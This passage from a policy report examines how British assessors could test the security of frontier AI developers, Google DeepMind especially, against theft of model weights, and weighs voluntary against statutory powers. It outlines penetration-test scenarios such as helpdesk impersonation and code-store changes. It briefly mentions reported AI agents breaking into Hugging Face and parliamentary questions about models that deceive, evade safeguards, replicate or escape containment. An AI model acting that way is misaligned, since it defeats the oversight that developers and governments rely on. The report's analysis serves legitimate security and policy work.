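| Give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences could limit the harm, and higher security would slow innovation |
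| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, though the weights are less useful without the systems around them |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have much more dangerous models |

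Google added "Level 2+" to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against disloyal insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, so a developer could meet this level and still lose its weights to a hostile state. The added measures may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises that simulate attacks by sophisticated hacking groups.

Google's newest models may not need more than that under the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its main findings, so the model had presumably not reached the threshold for level 3. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum, but the framework doesn't give a current rating.

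Google also allows itself to apply less than the recommended level of security. It can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, one company's poor security could justify another's. Google also argues that its recommendations will help society only if the whole field follows them. This is partly true, since a thief can go to the least protected developer, but Google's own security still affects how easily someone could steal Gemini's weights.

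The framework contains little about outside checks on security. Google tests its security infrastructure for weaknesses, but the framework doesn't specify whether outsiders do any of that testing. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, so it has not committed to the mandatory external reviews that RAND lists at SL2. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* does include independent testing, but it covers the model's weapons, cyber and manipulation risks rather than Google's security.

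If a model passes a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, possibly including its plans for reducing the risk. The framework doesn't name those authorities or require Google to share anything. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new 2+ standard but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with "limited external accountability".

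### The two memoranda of December 2025

Google DeepMind signed two agreements with the British government in December 2025. The broader one is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Hassabis signed it, but the legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View. The memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding, and lasts 36 months.

Under this memorandum, Google DeepMind gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and shares technical information about their abilities and emerging security risks. The two sides also plan to explore how AI could strengthen national cyber resilience. None of this includes checking how Google protects its own network or weights.

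Under the agreement's general terms, the two sides may not process personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement. This would matter if they extended the agreement to such a check, because a list of the people who can read a model's weights is personal data, and so are most access logs. They would need to sign a data sharing agreement before an assessor could take away even the most basic evidence.

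The second memorandum covers research with AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on model testing since November 2023 and agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint work on ways to monitor a model's reasoning and on AI's effects on users' wellbeing and the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the purpose similarly, and neither account mentions the company's own security.

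The memoranda would still help an assessor. Google's staff already know AISI's staff, and the government has a signed statement that both sides share a commitment to "secure, responsible AI development". Officials could propose an annex on developer security without starting a new relationship, though Google would be free to refuse.

### From a laptop in London to a customer

Suppose a researcher in London works on an unreleased Gemini model. The researcher logs in on a laptop to an account that gives access to code and experiments. The code runs on a training cluster, which produces the model's weights, and Google later copies the finished weights to the servers that run the model for customers.

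Google publishes little about these systems, so all the table's entries on control and location are inferences from the accounts and from how large technology companies usually work. The last column covers law already in force.

| Step | Who probably controls it | Where it probably is | Test by consent | Test under existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and account | Google's central security staff | Laptop in London; account system spread across several countries | Yes, and fairly easily | Only if Google's cloud service relies on the same system |
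| Code store | Google's central engineering staff | Several countries | Yes, if Google LLC agrees | Only if Google's cloud service relies on it |
| Training cluster | Google | Mostly the United States | Yes, with travel and probably American agreement | No |
| Serving computers | Google, including its cloud business | Many countries, perhaps including Britain | Yes, if customers' data stays protected | Partly, where they support a cloud service in Britain |
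| Suppliers | Separate companies | Several countries | Only if each supplier agrees | Mostly no |

An assessor could learn a lot from a London researcher's laptop and account. The NCSC could ask an approved firm to start with the laptop and password and see how close it could get to the model weights. The firm could also ring the helpdesk, pretend to be the researcher and ask for a new password. Under the Computer Misuse Act, Google LLC would probably have to authorise both tests.

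**The code store.** Someone who can change the code that trains or serves a model may be able to make that code send the weights elsewhere. For level 3, the framework suggests measures that prevent anyone from getting access alone. An assessor could test this by asking a London engineer to submit a harmless change and try to deploy it without a colleague's approval. If the attempt failed, the result would apply well beyond London, provided all of Google's engineers use the same system.

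The **training cluster** probably holds the most valuable copies of the weights. Training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that a fault does not force the company to start again. The framework notes that one model may have many checkpoints and versions. A late checkpoint could be almost as useful to a thief as the final model, so an assessor would need a list of every checkpoint and who can read it.

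British inspectors have no power to enter an American data centre. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably cover a large training site in Britain, but Google could move the training or the checkpoints abroad without closing the site.

Existing law covers more at Google DeepMind than at most developers, mainly because Google has a cloud business. If the cloud business and the AI researchers use the same login system, an inspector under the NIS Regulations could examine it to protect cloud customers and find a weakness that also exposes unreleased models.

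Google might argue that a particular research system is unrelated to the cloud service. The inspector would need Google's internal network plans to judge that argument, and might have to rely on Google for them.

Google designs its own AI chips, but it depends on other companies to manufacture them and to supply much of its other equipment and software. An assessor in London can ask how Google checks what these companies deliver, but Google can't authorise a test attack on them.

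Attackers might also get in through outside model testers. Isaac and Larter list Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the company's external experts, and AISI also has access to its models. Most testers probably can't download the weights, but a full assessment would have to confirm that for each account.

### How to read a result from London

A London-only assessment could cover the offices, laptops and local staff well. It could check some of the measures Google suggests for level 2+, such as background checks on people with sensitive access. It could also test whether an employee in London could spy without anyone noticing. These checks matter because a state might find it easier to recruit a researcher than to break Google's encryption.

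The assessment would not cover the same risks in other countries. Suppose 300 accounts can read the weights of an unreleased model, and 90 of them belong to people in London. If a hostile state has a one-in-500 chance of taking over each account in a year, independently of the rest, it has about a 45% chance of taking over at least one. If British assessors made the 90 London accounts completely secure, that chance would fall only to about 34%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a state that failed in London could put more effort into the other 210 accounts.

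The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out attacks on the data centres. Including those attacks would make the London work look even less valuable.

A test that starts in London would also be hard to keep within Britain. The researcher's first login may involve a server in another country, and the code may be on machines in a third. If Google authorised attacks only on equipment in Britain, the testers might have to stop within minutes. They would then report that they had not reached the weights, and a minister could easily take this to mean that Google's defences had held, when the testers had stopped because they lacked permission to continue.

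To avoid this, the report would have to list every point where the testers stopped and why. For example, "the server rejected the stolen password" is evidence of security, while "the server was outside the agreed scope" is not evidence either way.

A weakness found in London could extend well beyond it. If the helpdesk gave a stranger a researcher's password, Google would have the same weakness wherever that helpdesk served staff. Assessors would learn less if the helpdesk refused, because the staff who look after the training cluster might follow different rules.

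Detection has the same complication. If Google's security team noticed the attack on a London account within ten minutes, that would be a good result for a company-wide team, but the testers could not assume it would be as quick inside the training cluster, where normal traffic is much heavier and the alerts may be different.

The most useful assessment would therefore start in London and, with Google LLC's permission, follow the researcher's access to whatever systems it reached. British staff could do much of this work from British premises, but the American government might object once the testers reached American systems.

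### OpenAI, Anthropic and the American part of the job

OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London, but they are American companies with American leadership, and their London staff are less central to the business. An assessor could borrow a laptop at either office and run the same test as at Google, but would learn less from the premises and local staff, and would find it even harder to argue that the British office represented the company.

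The law is also less useful for assessing OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither has a conventional cloud business like Google's, so the NIS Regulations may not cover them at all. Both also rent much of their computing power, so a test that followed their weights would need permission from their data centre and cloud suppliers as well. Google alone could consent to most of such a test on its own systems, from the laptop to the serving computers.

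In all three cases, the United States would first have to agree not to object. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, so no company could assume that the White House would welcome British testers on the company's network. Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT describes the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal as a way to enhance cooperation in science and technology. The deal might be a starting point for talks, but the memorandum does not link it to security inspections.

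The United States would also have to supply people. British testers could travel, but a joint team would be more practical, with American staff examining data centres and British staff starting from the London offices. The NCSC and its American counterparts could agree the scenarios. Like GCHQ, American agencies could contribute secret intelligence, such as reports of attempts to recruit a developer's staff in California.

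The two governments would have to settle who could see the findings. If American officials classified the results from the data centres, AISI might receive only a short statement that the developer had passed. British ministers could not tell from this which attackers the testers had imitated or how far the testers had got. Ministers would need at least the scenarios, the limits on the test and the most serious weaknesses, even if the system names and technical details stayed in the United States.

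Someone would also need to make sure the developer fixed those weaknesses. A British regulator might be able to order repairs to a cloud service that British customers use, but not to a training cluster in another country. Britain would depend on the developer's goodwill, or on pressure from the American government, to get the cluster repaired.

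## The case for and against statutory powers

In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees called for new laws on AI. An assessor of developer security could use some of the powers they wanted, although neither committee was mainly concerned with stolen model weights. Ministers have accepted that outsiders should be able to check developers but have not decided who would do the checks or whether a developer could refuse them.

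### What the committees proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about safety. Such disagreements would be common in security assessments, because an assessor and a developer could easily differ over how urgent a repair is.

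The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Filling five of them could help someone who assesses developer security.

| Gap | How filling it could help a security assessor |
|---|---|
| Independent verification of safety claims | It would help if "nobody can steal our weights" counts as a safety claim |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | An inspector checking that a model can't get out would examine much of the network that a spy would use to get in |
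| Mandatory incident reporting | The assessor would learn of thefts, though only afterwards |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | This seems to be about companies that publish their weights, but a theft is just as hard to reverse |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An engineer could report an unguarded copy of the weights that no inspector had found |

The other five gaps are definitions of acceptable harm, legal powers of access to models, safety evidence before release, powers to halt deployment, and liability. These mainly concern models and the damage models do, and the full list includes no mention of theft.

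The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This might implicitly cover security, since a developer whose stolen model helped criminals attack a hospital would struggle to show that it had done enough. But any dispute over whether it had done enough would come after the theft.

MPs asked much more about AI systems escaping developers' control than about spies infiltrating the developers, probably because of the summer's incidents. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and how developers stop AI systems from escaping containment. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business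 Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) included possible questions for developers about deceptive models, evaded safeguards and unauthorised replication.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the regulation would cover the entire AI supply chain. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people whom AI systems harm, so its regulator might have more legal expertise than expertise in testing networks. But the committee also wants responsibility for preventing harm to sit with those best able to prevent it. That principle supports making developers responsible for securing their models, since a British hospital that uses a model cannot protect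 weights stored in California.

The campaign group ControlAI proposed making AISI an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. In its policy brief, written when Peter Kyle was technology secretary, the group said the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but this has not happened. Standards for frontier models could include rules on how the models are stored, but ControlAI's proposal is about their safety. There seems to be no prominent proposal for AISI and the NCSC to inspect developers' networks jointly.

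### The government's position

For most of 2026 ministers defended the voluntary arrangement. Asked about safeguards in January, Narayan pointed to existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and to AISI's work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, a minister told MPs that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, as Westminster Brief records.

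The government sounded much more worried by 29 November, when AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

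Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The passages he read describe a danger but contain no request for legal powers.

Burnham then proposed four guardrails as the start of an international discussion:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
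3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail is the obvious basis for a security assessment, but the fourth may be just as useful. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", and a developer can't do that if a hostile state can copy the weights.

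None of this is a legal duty yet. The government only "asked" companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help. The Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain would try to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services.

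Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wondered whether developers would follow the principles. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its work. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had signalled that "intervention is needed", according to Byrne's transcript.

### What developers have asked for

Developers' public statements broadly support Burnham's account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

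In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a different arrangement, in which independent technical experts would review models for an American standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. He compared it to Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers, according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to a CNN story cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

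Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) is the clearest about compulsion. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with qualified third parties also assessing models.

These statements are mostly about testing models. A company could support all of them and still object to an inspector asking who can read its model weights. Amodei's evaluators would probably come closest to a security assessment, because people working inside a laboratory might notice weaknesses such as an old server left running. Accepting an American watchdog also doesn't commit a developer to accepting a British one.

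### Four ways to run an assessment

Suppose assessors find an old research cluster that holds a late copy of an unreleased model. Sixty people can read the copy, but only five need to. The developer agrees this is a fault but wants to leave the cluster alone for three months, until a training run ends.

Under voluntary cooperation, the developer would decide. The great advantage of this arrangement is that it already exists, at least for models, and it has produced access that a law might not have. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, which a statute would probably not have required. Engineers who have invited assessors in might also mention an old cluster that the assessors hadn't asked about, whereas a company responding to a legal demand may answer only the question. Developers also sometimes act without outside pressure. In November, Amodei announced that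 Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

The main weakness of voluntary assessment is that developers with poor security have the most reason to refuse. If four of six developers agreed to an assessment, ministers would learn only about the four most willing to be examined, and a thief could try the other two. Anthropic's delay is encouraging, but the company chose its length and could end it.

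If Parliament gave AISI legal powers, AISI could order the developer to remove the 55 unnecessary accounts that day. It already knows the companies and how their researchers work, so it could judge whether the remaining five really need access. All developers would also face the same demands, so none would have to worry that a rival was revealing less. However, AISI would have to build an inspectorate, with network specialists, lawyers and an appeals procedure.

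If there were a separate regulator, AISI and the NCSC could remain advisers. AISI would advise on whether closing the cluster would damage useful research, and the NCSC on how likely a hostile state was to find it. The regulator would make the decision, publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could and defend it if the developer appealed. British cyber regulators already use the NCSC's advice in roughly this way.

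But a new regulator would take time to create. In a Lords debate in June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence on an AI bill's proposals first. The new body would also compete with AISI and the developers for the same specialists, to supervise perhaps half a dozen companies. If it also had to handle discrimination and privacy across the economy, as the human rights committee wants, the security of model weights might get little attention. Giving the job to an existing regulator would be quicker. Ofcom is one candidate because it already gathers evidence on whether telecoms companies are obeying the Huawei orders.

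The fourth design would require each developer to hire an approved private firm to test its security against a set standard, and to give the government the report. The NCSC already approves testing firms, and the developers would pay. The number of testers could also grow without the government having to match private salaries. This design resembles what some developers have proposed for their models, so they might resist it less.

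The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that institutions with a record of serving the public interest should conduct evaluations, since nobody, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests pairing an organisation like RAND with a civil liberties group. The argument is about American tests of models, but a firm that inspects networks may be just as reluctant to upset a client as one that tests models. The government could reduce this risk by controlling the work, as it did at the Huawei centre. It could choose the firm itself and read the draft reports.

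A private firm could report the old cluster but could not make the developer close it. The fourth design therefore needs a public body to enforce the firms' findings, and it would work best combined with the third. Approved firms would do most of the testing, while a regulator advised by AISI and the NCSC would set the scope of the tests and order repairs.

### Would compulsion cost AISI its access?

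Opponents of new powers can argue that AISI has much to lose from them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A developer that feared a fine might send AISI only the finished model on the day of release and the documents the law required, in which case AISI would learn less than it does now.

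The record only partly supports this fear. AISI's access failed in 2024 and again in 2026 without any British compulsion, so voluntary access is less secure than it looks. Banks still cooperate with their testers even though regulators could force them to. If Microsoft wants mandatory government testing and Amodei wants laws that require outside testing, they presumably don't expect a legal duty to ruin the relationship.

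Developers have less to lose than banks if they stop cooperating, though. The risk to AISI's access seems greatest if the people who ask for early access also impose the fines. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the powers to another body and barring that body from using what a company voluntarily told AISI during a model test to punish it. The regulator would still need to be free to investigate the same fault with its own powers. Otherwise, a developer could shield itself from punishment by disclosing its faults to AISI first.

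Ministers are also concerned about growth and want AI companies to invest in Britain. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the country would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust. The business committee agrees, and thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. This is plausible, but companies would probably care less about whether Parliament had passed a law than about its details, such as how many inspections they face and who reads the reports.

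### Researchers as enforcers

AISI finds weaknesses and helps developers fix them. If it also enforced the rules, it might have to fine a company for a safeguard that its own researchers had recommended. It might also be lenient with a developer whose next model it wanted to study, and the public would find it hard to tell whether it had been.

Staff who move between government and industry add to the difficulty. In the September letter, Onwurah said it was "a clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to remain chair of the research agency ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The complaint did not concern AISI, but it shows why an enforcer would need strict rules about outside jobs. Such rules could make it harder for AISI to hire researchers from developers.

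This is a strong argument against letting AISI set penalties, but a much weaker one against letting it collect facts. AISI's staff could establish, for example, that 60 people can read the model when only five need to, and another body could decide what the company must do. This would keep AISI's expertise in the assessment, but it would not completely remove the conflict, because a developer that lost a case would still know that AISI had supplied evidence against it.

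### GCHQ as a public judge

The NCSC would face a different objection because it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Some of its evidence would be secret, so developers couldn't see or challenge it. Customers would also have to take a favourable verdict on trust, and might suspect that GCHQ had its own reasons for wanting a flaw left open.

The Huawei reports are the best evidence on the other side, because an engineer could follow most of their reasoning. But the government was already wary of Huawei, and publishing the company's faults did Britain little harm. Google has signed agreements with the government and would be embarrassed if its faults were published, so the NCSC might come under pressure to soften the wording.

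The business committee's general principle is that the government should decide what risk is acceptable and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions. The NCSC could therefore choose the scenarios using secret intelligence, while a regulator based its orders on facts that the developer could check. For example, a warning about a foreign spy service might prompt an inspection of the old cluster, but the order would need to state only that 55 people had access without a reason. This wouldn't work if the only evidence against a supplier was secret. The developer would then have to accept the NCSC's word or go to a court that could examine the evidence in private.

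### Systems outside Britain

The business committee itself notes that companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Stronger UK powers would not give inspectors access to a data centre in Iowa, for example.

A law can still put duties on a company that sells to British customers. Parliament could require the company to produce a list of every copy of its weights, wherever each is held, or a report from a tester whom the regulator accepts. The company's staff abroad would do the work or let the testers in. The regulator would judge evidence from a data centre in Iowa, for example, without claiming any power to enter it.

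How well statutory powers worked would depend on what the developer stood to lose. Suppose Britain provides 3% of its revenue. A fine of 4% of worldwide turnover, the ordinary maximum in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as introduced, would exceed a year's British sales. The developer might comply with a modest request, but it would probably rather leave the British market than accept an order that delayed its next model by months. Ministers would know this and hesitate to issue such an order. The law would therefore be better at getting information than at forcing expensive changes.

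The American government could also tell a company not to answer, so Britain would need an agreement with Washington even if it passed a new law. The business committee has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Burnham's Manchester Compact might include mutual checks. In the simplest form of these checks, each government would accept security tests that the other had supervised, provided it could see the tests' scope and serious findings. Britain would have a better claim to those findings if its own law required developers to supply them.

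### The fewest powers that would work

Developers can already let assessors in voluntarily, so new powers are needed only where developers are likely to withhold consent. Four powers would probably be enough, and they should apply to companies that train frontier models in Britain or offer them to British customers.

| Power | What the regulator could do with it | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
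| Demand information | Get a list of every copy of the weights, who can read each one, and all recent security reports | The developers with the worst security decline to take part |
| Require a test | Make the developer hire an approved firm, and set the scope and starting points | The developer leaves the old cluster out of scope |
| Order a repair | Set a deadline for closing a serious hole, with a right of appeal | The developer waits until its training run ends |
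| Penalise refusal and false answers | Fine the company, or publish the fact that it refused | The other three powers are only requests |

The law would also need rules on who may use the results. AISI and the NCSC would have to see them to give useful advice. Developers, particularly American ones, would want the law to ban GCHQ from using their network plans for intelligence work, preferably with an independent judge overseeing the ban.

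An assessment could be done without several of the proposed powers. The business committee wants powers to restrict or halt deployment, and Amodei would let the government block risky training. Both might be sensible responses to a dangerous model, but assessors can check who is able to read a file without them. AISI does not need to become a regulator, and assessors do not need a copy of the weights. A right to enter premises would be useful in London, especially if a developer were hiding something, but most of the relevant machines are probably abroad. Parliament could add that right later if companies obstructed the tests.

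The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already gives regulators versions of all four powers over the companies it covers. The most direct way to extend these powers to frontier developers would be to bring the developers under the Bill's rules by name, with an explicit duty to protect their model weights from theft and tampering even when no customer's service is at risk.
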